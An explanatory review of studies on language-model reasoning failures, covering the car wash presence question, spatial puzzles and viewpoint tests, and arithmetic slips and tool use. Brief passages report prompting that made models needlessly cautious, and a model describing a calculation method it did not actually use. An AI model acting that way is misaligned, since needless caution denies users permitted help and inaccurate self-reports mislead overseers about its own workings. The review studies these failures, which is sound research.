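Scores that combine the two kinds of question can also mislead. In the 500-prompt test, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%, but it made the model worse at noticing unstated requirements. On questions with such a requirement, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from the versions without the requirement, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

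*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports that four prompting methods made models needlessly cautious without fixing the original failures. Allowing four reasoning models to think longer had the same effect.

None of this refutes Jo's result, because Li and colleagues used different instructions and did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their four models. Asking the same model about both the wash and the gift card would test the four-step structure more fairly.

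Automatic marking can also distort such comparisons. Li and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 mark answers from the minimal pairs after telling it the original requirement for both versions of each question. It rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where the requirement no longer applied. It made no mistakes on the same set when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. The selectivity scores avoid this problem because a simple program identifies which option the tested model chose.

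### Whether the question is fair

Many people objected that the question is odd or unclear. Someone who wants to use a car wash normally knows that the car has to be there, so a listener who takes the question seriously may suppose that something is unusual, perhaps that the car is already there. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* presents the puzzle as a test of how well a model guesses what a user intends. Some people thought the model should ask for clarification, but Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, replied that constant questions would "get annoying really quickly".

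The models' explanations don't fit the idea that they pictured an unusual situation. Jo estimates that about 70% of the failed responses treated the question as only about distance, and another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. One of these responses told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival. The prompt about Sarah also ruled out the car already being at the car wash, and the model still failed in 14 of 20 attempts.

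The objection is somewhat persuasive for the original question. More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey chose walking. The car wash pair from the 500-prompt test also failed validation by human raters, even after a rewrite, so it is not in CORE-100. Either version in the pair could have caused the failure, since raters may have disagreed about whether to walk for the gift card. But the objection is much less persuasive for the presence questions that passed, because people largely agreed on the answers and models still got 27% of them wrong.

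### Newer models and new questions

The original question is no longer a good test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says models have since learned it from the web. When Opper later ran the question on its own site, Sonar Pro chose to drive and cited the car wash test itself, including which models pass it. A reworded version may still work. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, reports that most systems still failed one in a small informal trial in May 2026.

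DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, correctly answered only 58% of the presence questions in the 500-prompt test. So Hay's view that the failures came mostly from small models, or from larger ones with their reasoning switched off, can't be the whole explanation.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, though not the leading ones of late 2026, on 1,145 new tasks. All the tasks are impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and each includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. A model succeeds only if it points out the problem and declines to carry out the task.

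| Model | Pointed out the problem and declined | Noticed the problem but went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |

Wu and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that a strong model had failed, so these rates do not show how often models fail in everyday use. They are more informative when compared with Li and colleagues' results. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the ten models in that study, but it did worse on Wu and colleagues' tasks than all but two of the 12 models tested. The minimal pairs always offer the right action as one of two options, whereas in Wu and colleagues' tasks the model has to object to the request without any hint that objecting is an option.

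Models did worse on tasks with more numbers. Yet when Wu and colleagues removed the task and asked about the underlying fact, models that had noticed the problem but gone ahead with the task anyway could often state the fact. They also report that prompting alone closes much of the gap. Like Jo's, such a prompt would need to be checked on ordinary tasks where nothing is wrong.

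## A dog's leash around lampposts and other problems of space

Some problems need a more detailed picture of the situation than the car wash question does. In one problem, a dog runs around lampposts on a retractable leash that always winds in its slack. None of the eight models in Boye and Moëll's study solved it.

The owner stands at (0,0), and distances are in metres. The problem starts with an example with one lamppost, at (1,3). If the dog runs to (5,0), then to (0,5) and back to its owner, the leash loops around the post. The leash is then 2√10 metres long, the distance to the post and back.

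The task has six lampposts, two near the owner at (1,3) and (3,1), and four farther away at (3,6), (6,3), (7,9) and (9,7). The dog runs to (6,0), then twice around the circuit (0,6), (6,12), (12,6), (6,0), and then back to (0,0). The solver must find the leash's length, rounded up to a whole metre. The paper's main text gives only one circuit, but its appendix gives two, and two models' replies also mention two windings.

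### Where the leash catches

The circuit is a tilted square with the four far posts inside it and the two near posts outside, so when the leash tightens, it wraps twice clockwise around the four far posts.

The leash also catches on one of the near posts, at (3,1). The dog left along the bottom edge, below this post, and came back the same way. A straight line from the far post at (6,3) to the owner would pass above the near post, through (3,1.5). The leash can't jump over a lamppost, so it bends around this one on the way out and on the way back. It never touches (1,3), the post from the example.

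Boye and Moëll draw the tight leash without printing its length, so the calculation here starts from the coordinates.

| Stretch of leash | Length in metres |
|---|---|
| (0,0) to (3,1) | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| (3,1) to (3,6) | 5 |
| (3,6), (7,9), (9,7), (6,3) and back to (3,6) | 5 + √8 + 5 + √18 ≈ 17.07 |
| (3,6), (7,9), (9,7), (6,3) again | 5 + √8 + 5 ≈ 12.83 |
| (6,3) to (3,1) | √13 ≈ 3.61 |
| (3,1) to (0,0) | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
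| Total | 44.83 |

The answer is 45. A solver who overlooks the bend at (3,1) gets 43.3 m and answers 44. With a single circuit, the answer would be 28.

o1 seems to have treated the example as a recipe, adding up the distances from the owner to some of the lampposts and back. deepseek-r1 came to the same conclusion, although its working had noticed that the leash goes around the four far posts twice. o3-mini claimed that the dog circles these posts once clockwise and once anticlockwise, so that "the two windings cancel each other". It answered 2√10, the length from the example.

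The dog runs clockwise both times. If the second circuit did undo the first, nothing would hold the leash and it would wind in completely, so 2√10 doesn't follow even from o3-mini's premise. That length is also only 6.3 m, while the nearest of the four far posts is 6.7 m from the owner. Even a rough picture of the scene would show that the leash is too short to reach the posts it is supposed to have been wound around.

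Boye and Moëll consider the problem easy for a person with pen and paper, since the only mathematics it requires is the distance formula. They didn't test any people, though, and some would probably miss the bend at (3,1).

### A race around a pool

Another problem combines spatial reasoning with strategy. A square swimming pool has opposite corners at (0,0) and (2,2). A swimmer and a runner start together at (0,0), and the runner is twice as fast. The swimmer wins by reaching either (1,2) or (2,1) before the runner gets there. The solver has to say who wins if both do their best.

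Swimming straight to (1,2) takes √5 ≈ 2.24 time units, but the runner needs only 3/2 = 1.5. The swimmer should instead head for the centre, from which it can still turn to either (1,2) or (2,1). This takes √2 ≈ 1.41 time units, while the runner covers 2.83 units of distance. If the runner has gone towards (1,2), the swimmer turns to (2,1) and arrives after a total of 2.41 time units. The runner's route there is 5 units around the edge, which takes 2.5 time units.

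Boye and Moëll consider only a runner who sets off at once and keeps going, but the swimmer also beats one who waits or turns back. From the centre, the swimmer needs one more time unit, in which the runner covers 2 units. The runner is within 2 units of both targets only on the stretch between them that includes the corner (2,2). This stretch begins 3 units from the start, so the runner cannot reach it within 1.41 time units.

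Only o1 solved the problem. o1-preview had the runner take an impossible route through the water, and most of the other models answered that the runner would win by being faster. That answer is tempting because the swimmer wins by only a small margin, and a runner 2.1 times as fast as the swimmer would beat this strategy.

deepseek-r1 named the right winner but told the swimmer to choose a target at random, "ensuring a 50% chance of winning", which contradicts its own verdict. A random choice wouldn't help anyway. The runner could watch for 0.7 time units to see where the swimmer was going and still get there first.

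The models that failed may have represented the pool correctly but missed the option of changing direction halfway. The dice and cube problems, too, require more than spatial reasoning, so these failures can't show how much of the difficulty is spatial.

### Spatial problems that models solved

Some of the fifty problems look just as spatial but gave the models less trouble. In one, a ball leaves the corner of a 5 by 11 pool table at 45 degrees, and the solver has to count how many times it bounces before it lands in a corner. The ball crosses the width every 5 units and the length every 11, so it first reaches a corner after 55 units in each direction. By then it has crossed the width 11 times, with 10 bounces between crossings, and the length 5 times, with 4 bounces. The answer is 14, and six of the eight models reached it with a correct solution.

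In another problem, a screen shows letters as patterns of dots in seven rows, and the solver has to find the letter whose rows have 4, 2, 2, 4, 2, 2 and 4 dots. The answer is B. Only the four reasoning models solved it.

Both problems reduce to counting. The ball problem has a well-known method, but for the leash problem the solver must first work out which posts the leash touches before any such shortcut is available.

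In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-preview six problems from the German Physics Olympiad. They collected 600 solutions and marked them with the competition's own scoring schemes. Both models beat the student participants on average, but neither could work out how air molecules bounce off a cone-shaped tip. The researchers attributed this failure to a poor spatial representation of the set-up.

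In a problem about a capsizing iceberg, neither GPT-4o nor o1-preview accounted for the energy of the displaced water when working out whether the iceberg would tip over. GPT-4o correctly calculated how much of the ice was under water but often left this out when calculating the change in energy. o1-preview nearly always included it and scored higher on this problem than the students.

These results are not enough to support the suggestion by Tschisgale and colleagues that language models, unlike people, can't build and examine coherent models of physical systems. In its error with the underwater ice, GPT-4o failed to use a result it already had, and a newer model largely avoided this error.

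### Directions on a map and directions from a viewpoint

Tests made of many short text questions can isolate spatial ability better. For *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) had people describe photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and other rooms, then asked models 485 questions about the descriptions. Some descriptions are map-like and use compass directions or other fixed reference points. Others are viewer-centred and use phrases such as "to the left of the bed", and a third group mixes the two.

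Most of the models were small, but the researchers included the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 for comparison. The last two columns of the table cover only questions about where things are. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Map-like, all questions | Viewer-centred, all questions | Map-like, positions | Viewer-centred, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.7% | 58.7% | 89.3% | 42.9% |
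| Qwen3-8B | 80.1% | 56.5% | 89.3% | 42.9% |
| OpenPangu-7B | 81.4% | 52.2% | 87.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.6% | 47.8% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5% | 41.3% | 51.8% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2% | 32.6% | 19.6% | 25.0% |

The overall scores understate the gap, because nearly a third of the viewer-centred questions only require the model to repeat a stated fact. On position questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's score falls by more than half. There were only 28 viewer-centred position questions, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

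Some of the drop may come from ambiguity in the questions. "To the left of the bed" can mean the left of someone lying in it or of someone looking at it from the door. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the far smaller Qwen3-8B each got 12 of the 28 right, which would be surprising if the questions mainly measured ability. The study reports no human scores that could settle this.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that changing perspective is the main bottleneck. This is plausible for the small models, which scored between 31% and 66% on questions that required it. But DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.3% of these questions right, above its average of 80.6%. None of these questions concerned a viewer-centred description, so the weakness in the last column of the table must have another cause.

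One reported error is easier to interpret. A person lies on their back with their head to the north, and the model has to say which direction is on their left. The answer is east, but models tended to answer west. West would be right for someone standing and facing north, which is how people usually orient themselves when reading a map.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found an even steeper drop in a larger test, which described simulated homes to 13 models in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of simple questions about objects but only about a quarter of those that involved a viewpoint. No model that reliably answered the simple questions did even half as well on the viewpoint questions in any language.

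However, the viewpoint score combines tasks on which the same model can perform very differently. In English, GPT-4o correctly converted a viewer's direction into a compass-style one 45.4% of the time but answered only 1.9% of the rotation questions correctly. Gemma-3-27B scored 3.3% on the conversions and 36.7% on the rotations. If both models simply lacked a sense of viewpoint, they should have failed at the same tasks.

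### Do the models lack an inner picture?

People often solve the leash problem by drawing or picturing it. Language models work with text, so perhaps they fail because they have nothing to look at.

The best evidence against this comes from a task that psychologists once thought required mental images. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) asked models and 100 people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. They used 60 such items, 48 of them new, and other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted the resulting shape.

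| Solver | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |

The top three clearly beat the human average. o3's lead is less certain because it misses the threshold the study set to account for its many comparisons. The human participants heard the instructions and weren't allowed to draw, so they had to rely on imagination too.

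o3 did worse when it generated an image at each step. McCarty and Morales suggest that this is because image generators are bad at combining shapes as instructed. They conclude that language alone may be enough for the task. One of their 100 participants reported having no mental images and had the fifth-highest score. One person's score is weak evidence, but it fits other studies in which people without mental images do almost as well as everyone else.

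If models fail because they lack a picture, giving them one should also help. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested this with 40 picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows a stack of small cubes and three other stacks, and the solver has to find which of the three is not a rotated copy of the first. GPT-5.2 solved half of the puzzles unaided, while people in an earlier study solved about 79%.

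The researchers then connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stored the stacks as 3D objects, turned them on command and sent back pictures. GPT-5.2 scored between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs, so at best it solved five more puzzles. When the program could also return every stack to a standard position, in which matching stacks look identical, GPT-5.2 solved between 85% and 97.5% of the puzzles.

It could therefore compare two pictures but not make good use of the rotations in between. In a separate check, the researchers showed it an object before and after a 15-degree turn, and it named the direction of the turn correctly in only one of six cases. Hayashi and Hirata conclude that models lack basic visual skills, such as detecting depth and movement.

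This explains why an external picture helped so little, but it has limited bearing on the leash problem, where the text gives every position exactly and a model doesn't have to read an image.

### Is there too little text about such things?

People rarely write down how a leash settles around posts, because they can see it happen. A model's training text may therefore contain few descriptions of such scenes and many of more standard ones. This would explain why models put west on the left of someone lying on their back, and why o3-mini reused the length from the example. It would also fit the success with the pool table, a familiar puzzle.

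None of these studies tests the idea directly by training a model on more text of this kind. If the missing experience is visual, a model that also learned from images should do better. McCarty and Morales compared two related open models on their imagery task. Qwen 3 VL, which learned from images and text, scored 1.99, and the text model Qwen 3 scored 1.58. The difference could be due to chance, and both models did far worse than people.

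### Are there too many steps to track?

A solver can find the tight leash without a picture by going through the corners of the dog's path one at a time and checking whether any post lies in the triangle formed by a corner and its two neighbours. The leash pulls straight if the triangle is empty and catches on any posts inside it. Each check is simple arithmetic with coordinates, and a short program could do them all. The hard part is making a long series of checks and remembering where the leash is after each one.

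If this is the main problem, more working should help, because the model can write down each intermediate position. More working often does help. The table includes results from the imagery task, Pan and colleagues' viewpoint questions, and *PlanarBench* (2026), in which models lay out networks of points and lines.

| Task | Model | Less working | More working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined letters, out of 5 | GPT-5 | 2.04 | 3.35 |
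| Viewpoint questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.2% | 42.7% |
| Drawing networks, out of 199 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39.5 | 95.5 |
| Drawing networks, out of 199 | GPT-5 | 124.5 | 124.0 |

Models also do worse when they have more things to track. In *PlanarBench*, scores fell steadily as the number of lines in the network grew, and models solved fewer than 2% of the tasks with 11 or 12 lines.

More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5 was no better at drawing networks with a higher reasoning setting, and asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step lowered its score on the viewpoint questions by 15.6 points. On the leash problem, deepseek-r1 wrote out its reasoning and correctly identified the two windings, but still reached the wrong conclusion.

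Pan and colleagues also gave some of their questions to people, at least three per language, who had to answer from the text without taking notes. The participants scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, and the researchers conclude that working memory is the bottleneck for both people and models.

This result is weak evidence. The groups were tiny, and a skipped question counted as wrong. A score of exactly zero everywhere suggests people gave up or misunderstood the required format, rather than tried and made mistakes. The researchers plan to repeat the test with notes allowed, which would be much more informative. They predict the models' average score on viewpoints will rise from about 14% to between 35% and 50%.

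Of the three explanations, the one that problems take too many steps has the most support, because scores changed when researchers changed the amount of working. But it can't explain every error. Working out which side of a person lying on their back faces east takes very few steps, and the habit of reading maps with north at the top better explains errors on that problem.

### Coordinates and drawings

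How a problem describes a space can matter as much as the space itself. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same mazes in two forms. One listed every open passage between neighbouring squares, such as (0,0) to (0,1). The other drew the maze in characters, with # for a wall and a dot for an open square.

When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of the smaller mazes from the lists but only 16% to 34% from the drawings. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have no stable map of the maze, since a solver with one should be able to use either form. But the drawings are also harder to read. The list states which squares connect, while a model reading the drawing has to work out which characters are above one another in one long string of text.

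Drawing the answer doesn't seem to help either. On a broad spatial test in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4, the best model that answered in words, scored 61.0%, and GPT Image 2, the best that answered with a picture, scored 54.5%. People scored 87.8%. The two scores come from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of drawing.

Exact coordinates look more promising. For *SpaceAct*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had ten models move bricks and solve mechanical puzzles in a simulated 3D world that they saw only through camera images. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra, scored between 4.8 and 79.1 out of 100 on the 44 hardest tasks. The researchers then gave the three strongest models extra help on eight of the tasks:

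| Help | Score | Collisions per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 5.2 |
| A correct plan | 80.3 | 5.2 |
| A correct plan and exact coordinates | 96.6 | 0.5 |

So once the models had a plan, most of their remaining errors came from misjudging where things were. The experiment gave them coordinates in addition to a plan, so it doesn't show how much coordinates alone would help. The leash problem gives the coordinates, but the solver has to work out the plan.

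None of the text-only tests includes a leading model from the second half of 2026. The most recent results are also hard to compare, because Gemini 3 Pro beat people at imagining letters while other models failed most questions about viewpoints. A current model would probably find the 45 metres of leash if it had enough room to work through the problem or a tool that runs code, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

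## Mistakes in calculation

A calculation slip is an arithmetic mistake made while using the right method. Suppose a cinema has 23 rows of 18 seats and 45 seats are broken. The number of usable seats is 23 × 18 − 45 = 414 − 45 = 369. A solver who writes 23 × 18 = 404 and answers 359 has made a slip. Adding the broken seats to get 414 + 45 = 459 is a wrong method, even though the arithmetic is correct.

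Replacing the numbers with letters separates mistakes in calculation from mistakes in reasoning. With r rows of s seats and b broken ones, the solution that ended in 359 becomes rs − b, which is correct, so a calculator would have prevented the mistake. The one that ended in 459 becomes rs + b, which gives the wrong answer even when calculated correctly.

### Problems built to provoke slips

Calculation and algebra account for 135 of the 634 labels in the classification of MATH errors, but the share depends heavily on the problems. Zhang and Graf wrote problems that they expected models to get wrong, ten of each of three types:

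- Multiply two five-digit numbers.
- Find two two-digit numbers from their sum and product. If the sum is 50 and the product 609, then x² − 50x + 609 = 0, and the numbers are 21 and 29.
- Find positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 3y². Here x = 6 and y = 12 work, since both sides are 432.

Each model tried every problem three times. The table shows how many of the 30 answers were right.

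| Model | Multiplication | Sum and product | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

DeepSeek-R1 got only four products right, which is surprising for a reasoning model. Zhang and Graf attribute this to "overthinking", because the model reflected at length on intermediate steps and lost track of parts it needed.

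For the types of problem that a model had not fully solved, Zhang and Graf split the solutions into steps and had o1 label each one. A step that followed correctly from an earlier mistake counted as right. Procedural errors, which include arithmetic slips and miscopied numbers, were the most common. Conceptual errors were rarer and occurred mainly in the equations. Zhang and Graf chart the counts by model and problem type but give no overall percentage. Such a figure would in any case reflect their decision to make a third of the test pure multiplication.

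The labels probably also undercount slips. DeepSeek-V3 got two products wrong, yet none of its multiplication steps is labeled as a clear error. Zhang and Graf suggest that predicting tokens makes models prone to subtle inaccuracies. But each wrong product must have entered the solution at some step, so the labeling must have missed it.

### Bigger numbers in the same story

In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) automated the test with letters. They turned 250 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one 1,000 times with numbers up to 99 and 1,000 times with numbers up to 9,999. Another language model then rewrote each solution with letters in place of numbers. They counted a solution as a calculation error if its answer was wrong but its formula matched the template. The table gives averages for six open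 models, and its last column averages the models' individual shares.

| Numbers | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors | Calculation share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| Up to 99 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 59.0% |
| Up to 9,999 | 44.8% | 19.2% | 71.6% |

Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest of the six models, solved 52.1% of the problems with the largest numbers. On another 39.9%, it used the right formula but miscalculated, so its method was sound on about 92% of them. This fits the finding that larger numbers account for part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic.

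It is less clear why reasoning errors double when only the numbers change. The rewriting worked about 90% of the time in a preliminary check, and a failed rewrite of a sound solution would look like a reasoning error. If the failure rate was the same throughout, failed rewrites could explain about half of the rise. The original problems also came from GSM8K's training set, so the models may have seen the solutions before.

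### Tokens and carries

Calculation is difficult for language models partly because of how they receive numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in that number but for 123,000 in 123456, so the model has to infer the place value from the tokens that follow.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers and write only the answer. They used 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model's accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

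Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. The other is a carrying error, where the model carries when the digits in a column add up to 9 or fails to carry when they add up to 10.

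GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. But models that tokenize numbers one digit at a time misaligned them more often overall, so uneven tokens can't be the whole explanation.

Carries are awkward because a model writes a number from left to right, while carries go from right to left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 1 + 2 plus any carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the sum of the units, which the model has not written yet.

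*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead when adding, and guess whether to carry if that column adds up to 9. By its calculation, this rule would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time. Two small models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, were right between 94.6% and 98.0% of the time, depending on the prompt.

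The match is less exact than it looks, because the calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the solver would have to guess in a tenth of the problems and would get 95% right. Three of the four measured results are above 97%, so the models probably make some use of digits further to the right. But both models made errors in the first digit mainly when the tens digits added up to 9, as the rule predicts.

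### How a model adds and multiplies

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without written working. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to find its own way to calculate. A marker therefore can't rely on such an explanation to find where a mental sum went wrong.

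Other models seem to split the work by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. While Llama 3 8B was calculating 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its "units" neurons with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573. Swaps of this kind produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, so these neurons affect the answer but aren't the only part of the model that does. The main experiments used only sums without carries, in which each digit can be calculated separately.

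Multiplication needs more carries. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked five small open models for 16,991 products, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four, without letting them write out any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and accuracy generally fell as more columns needed a carry. Its wrong answers were 1.1% off on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This pattern was weaker in two related models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

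Small errors are hard to spot. In the cinema problem, a rough estimate of 20 × 20 = 400 would not expose the mistake of getting 404 instead of 414. A divisibility check would, because 18 is a multiple of 9, so the digits of the product must add up to a multiple of 9, and the digits of 404 add up to 8.

### Slips in long solutions

A small error rate matters more in a long solution. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ.

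| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A solver that gets each step right with probability p has a chance s of completing ln(s)/ln(p) steps without an error. For an even chance (s = 0.5), that is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. In this example, a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step lets the solver complete a solution ten times as long with the same chance of success.

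Some slips can reasonably be treated as independent of each other. Bie and colleagues selected additions with exactly 15 borderline carries and recorded how many each model got right before its first carry error. The results were often close to the formula's predictions, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to get the last carry wrong.

In a written solution, though, a model can correct its mistakes. If it corrects half of them, a step accuracy of 99% effectively becomes 99.5%, and the chance of getting 20 steps right rises from 82% to 90%. A second solver can help too. When two GPT-4o agents discussed the five-digit products in Zhang and Graf's study, they got 14 of 30 right, compared with two for GPT-4o alone.

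Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, looking up a number between −99 and 99 at each step and adding it. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 steps. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, about half would still have been error-free after 69 steps. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models, including larger ones, made more mistakes later on. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were unaffected by the planted errors.

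Sinha and colleagues also measured how many of these steps a model could carry out in one reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, this implies about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. In a 20-step problem with numbers this small, GPT-5 would make an error about once in 500 attempts.

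### How often models slip without tools

Language models still depend on written working for harder arithmetic. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. Almost all of them sorted and compared numbers perfectly, and they added very well even with little or no reasoning. Models that used little or no reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division. Only long written working improved the results, and it could take between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

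Kreitner and colleagues prefer to change how models receive numbers. They encode each number as a single token that contains its binary form, and small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

Everyday sums are much easier than these, so a leading model should rarely get one wrong if it writes out its working. But none of these studies measured everyday sums or rounding in the leading models of late 2026. Rounding errors in word problems are often mistakes of method rather than calculation. For example, if a group of pensioners needs 8.2 buses, rounding to 8 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves eight of them without a seat, so the answer should be 9.

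### What a calculator or code leaves unsolved

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on Bie and colleagues' long additions when it could run code, which it usually did by writing a short Python script. It still gave some wrong answers because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the result. A calculator cannot prevent a copying error like the one Amjad and colleagues show in the problem about the two daughters' flowers.

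*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested how well models predict the output of code. Giving the models a tool corrected 58% of the failures that the researchers had classed as computation errors. The other 42% remained, so some of them may have had a further cause.

A tool also can't help when a model sets up the wrong calculation. If the model subtracts the five small kiwis, a calculator will do the subtraction correctly and return 185, which is the wrong answer.

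Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models with and without code on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. For problems with correct answers, GPT-5 also acted as a judge, comparing each model's two solutions and choosing the one with fewer errors.

| Model | Right without code | Right with code | Judge preferred the solution without code |
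|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that access to code makes the reasoning worse, because models run numerical checks where they should give an argument. The judge's preferences support this only weakly, since they are close to even on average and favour the solutions with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from code. The judge's preference for solutions without code generally grew as a model used the tool more, but harder problems may also prompt more use of the tool.

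They also report that errors shifted from arithmetic towards logic and unsupported assumptions. Some of that shift is automatic, because removing arithmetic errors raises the share of the others.

The danger they describe is real on some problems. A program can answer the question about the columns of primes, but even if it checked a million rows of the powers of two, the solver would still need the proof.
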